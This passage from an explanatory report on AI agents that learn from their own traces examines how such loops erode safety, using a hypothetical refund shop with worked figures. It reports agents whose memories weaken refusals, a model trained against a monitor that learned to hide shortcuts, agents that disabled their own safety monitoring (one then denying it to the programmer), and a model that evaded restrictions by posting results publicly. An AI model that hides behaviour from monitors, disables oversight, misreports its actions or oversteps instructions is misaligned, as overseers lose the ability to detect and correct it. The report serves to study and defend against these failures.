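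Annotators also examined cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For most models, the main cause was usually a stored procedure that the agent applied where it shouldn't have. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent produce correctly formatted output. Those agents had seemed safe earlier because they couldn't write a valid plan. Part of the measured decline in safety therefore comes from greater competence, although the harm would be just as real.

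Shao and colleagues hypothesize some broader causes. Developers add safety training late, so it may be shallow and easily eroded. Agents may also trust their own past too much, and repeated feedback may strengthen their focus on completing tasks and pleasing users.

An obvious remedy for memories that lack examples of refusal is to add some. Zhao and colleagues mixed lessons from 50 harmful tasks into the memory. Lessons about refusing largely stopped the rise in successful attacks, even when the memory also included lessons from harmful tasks that the agent had completed. But the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. In the refund shop, this would mean fewer false allows and more false blocks, so a team trying this remedy would have to measure both.

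### When nearly every report asks for looser rules

The refund shop's own feedback is also lopsided. Under version 12, the guardrail wrongly blocked 1,980 actions a week and wrongly allowed 100. If customers complain about 10% of the wrong blocks, the shop gets 198 complaints a week. If staff or banks report 2% of the wrongly allowed actions, it gets 2 reports. So 198 of the 200 complaints and reports, or 99%, are reasons to loosen the rules.

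Loosening the guardrail is partly right, since false blocks make up 95% of the errors, but the reports don't show when to stop. Suppose software loosens the guardrail after each week's reports, and each update removes a fifth of the false blocks but increases false allows by 40%. The last column counts $10 for each false block, as in the emergency block example, and $45 for each wrongly paid refund.

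| Updates so far | False blocks | False allows | Complaints about blocks | Reports of false allows | Share asking for looser rules | Weekly cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,980 | 100 | 198 | 2 | 99% | $24,300 |
| 1 | 1,584 | 140 | 158 | 3 | 98% | $22,100 |
| 2 | 1,267 | 196 | 127 | 4 | 97% | $21,500 |
| 3 | 1,014 | 274 | 101 | 5 | 95% | $22,500 |
| 4 | 811 | 384 | 81 | 8 | 91% | $25,400 |
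| 5 | 649 | 538 | 65 | 11 | 86% | $30,700 |

The first two updates save money, but each later one costs more than it saves. After the fifth, the guardrail misses 27% of violations, yet 86% of reports are still about false blocks, which push the loop towards looser rules. The reports would be evenly split only if false allows outnumbered false blocks five to one. Total reports have also fallen from 200 to 76, so a manager who judged the loop by complaints would think it was improving every week.

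This can happen even when every report is true. In its simulations, LiSA worked fairly well when some reports were randomly wrong, but that is a different problem. The thumbs-up ratings that contributed to the faulty GPT-4o release were misleading in a similar way to the true reports here.

In principle, the shop can correct for the imbalance by dividing each count by the share of that type of error that people report. That gives 198 / 0.10 = 1,980 false blocks and 2 / 0.02 = 100 false allows. But one extra report of a false allow would raise the second estimate by 50, and the shop can learn the reporting rates only by labelling actions that nobody reported. A weekly random sample measures the errors more directly. With the two-group sample described earlier, the typical estimate of false allows would rise from 80 to about 430 over the five updates.

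A reviewer who saw only the complaints would probably approve every update. With the shop's review sheet, they would reject the first one, because the sheet lists the 40 violations that the update would newly allow. That is a loss of 2 percentage points, twice the permitted margin.

### Training an agent against its own monitor

A loop can also train the agent on the guardrail's or monitor's verdicts to make flagged behaviour less likely. The agent can avoid a penalty by behaving better or by making bad behaviour harder to detect, and a penalty based only on the monitor's flags doesn't distinguish between the two.

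Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

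The refund shop would run a similar risk if it trained its agent to get fewer blocks. Rule R4 takes its dates from the delivery record, so the agent can't get around it by changing its wording. A fraud check that reads the agent's own summary of the conversation is easier to evade, because the agent could learn to leave out suspicious details. The agent would then be blocked less often, and the shop might conclude that it had become more honest.

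The shop can penalise a wrongly paid refund, once the payment record confirms it, without penalising the agent's reasoning. It can also keep at least one check out of training. If the number of flags from the checks used in training falls while the separate check finds as many violations as before, the agent has probably learned to hide violations from the training checks.

### Agents that switched off their monitoring

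In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off the security alerts while repairing a testing system under instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not done so.

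OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. It said it had no satisfying explanation and could not yet tell whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

These agents weren't learning from traces, but the cases are relevant to any loop where an agent can edit the software around it. An employee at the refund shop might ask a coding agent to stop test messages from cluttering the support channel. If fraud alerts use the same channel, the agent could switch them off too. The shop would then have fewer traces of fraud to learn from, whether or not the agent meant to evade monitoring.

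A person who reviewed either change separately would probably notice it, since a line that disables alerts is easy to understand, but it would be easier to miss within a large code change. Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable check, as the second case shows. The monitoring system should instead send a regular test alert from an account that the agent can't edit, and raise an alarm if the test alert doesn't arrive.

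### Turning real incidents into tests

OpenAI had dealt with an earlier set of failures by putting people back in control. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have given up. In one case it posted results on a public site, although its user had told it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behaviour.

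OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It found that the model followed instructions less reliably late in a long run, so it trained the model to remember them. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. If the monitor detects a possible attempt to bypass a limit, it pauses the session, and the user decides whether to continue.

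OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity and restored limited access. It had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since. The account includes no catch rates or false-alarm counts. OpenAI described the first safeguards as deliberately conservative and said staff were still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

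Production traces are used here as they were in the refund shop, but people decide when to stop and resume. Testing safeguards on the incidents that prompted them can't show how the safeguards will handle a new kind of failure. Given that uncertainty, it was sensible to restore only partial access and monitor it.

### Which failures a reviewer would notice

Human review works best when the fault is visible in the text of a single change. Reviewers would also need test results to catch several of these failures, because the fault isn't visible there.

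| Failure | Sign | Would a reviewer plausibly catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions work against the task | Summaries become as long as the source | Yes, by reading the instructions |
| Self-training weakens refusals | The model refuses fewer requests from a fixed set of harmful ones | Not by reading the training data |
| The agent saves one misleading lesson | A sudden rise in refunds that nobody requested | Yes, by reading the lesson before its first use |
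| Harmless memories accumulate | Refusals decline as the memory grows | No, because each note looks sensible |
| The agent adopts unsafe code | A security scan or unexpected network traffic | A programmer might, but could miss well-hidden code |
| A new workflow favours harmful answers | The agent refuses less often under the new workflow | Unlikely, because the workflow looks harmless |
| Complaints push the rules one way | Complaints fall while sampled false allows rise | Yes, if the review sheet lists newly allowed violations |
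| Training hides behaviour from a monitor | Flags fall, but an independent check finds as many violations | Not from the flags alone |
| An agent switches off monitoring | Alerts or traces stop arriving | Yes, if the change is up for review separately |

Testing the agent after every update on a fixed set of requests it should refuse would cover three of these rows. Ten requests are enough to detect a collapse like that of the coding agent in Shao and colleagues' study, whose refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. An agent would almost never fail to refuse two or more of the ten at the old rate, but would do so about 98% of the time at the new rate.

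Slow declines take far more testing to detect. A team that drew new requests for each test would need about 4,300 per test to have an 80% chance of distinguishing attack success rates of 52% and 55%, as in Zhao and colleagues' longest run. It would need fewer if it reused the same requests, but the loop must not learn from them. Comparing each version with a fixed early one, as Lonkar recommends for protected measures, also helps.
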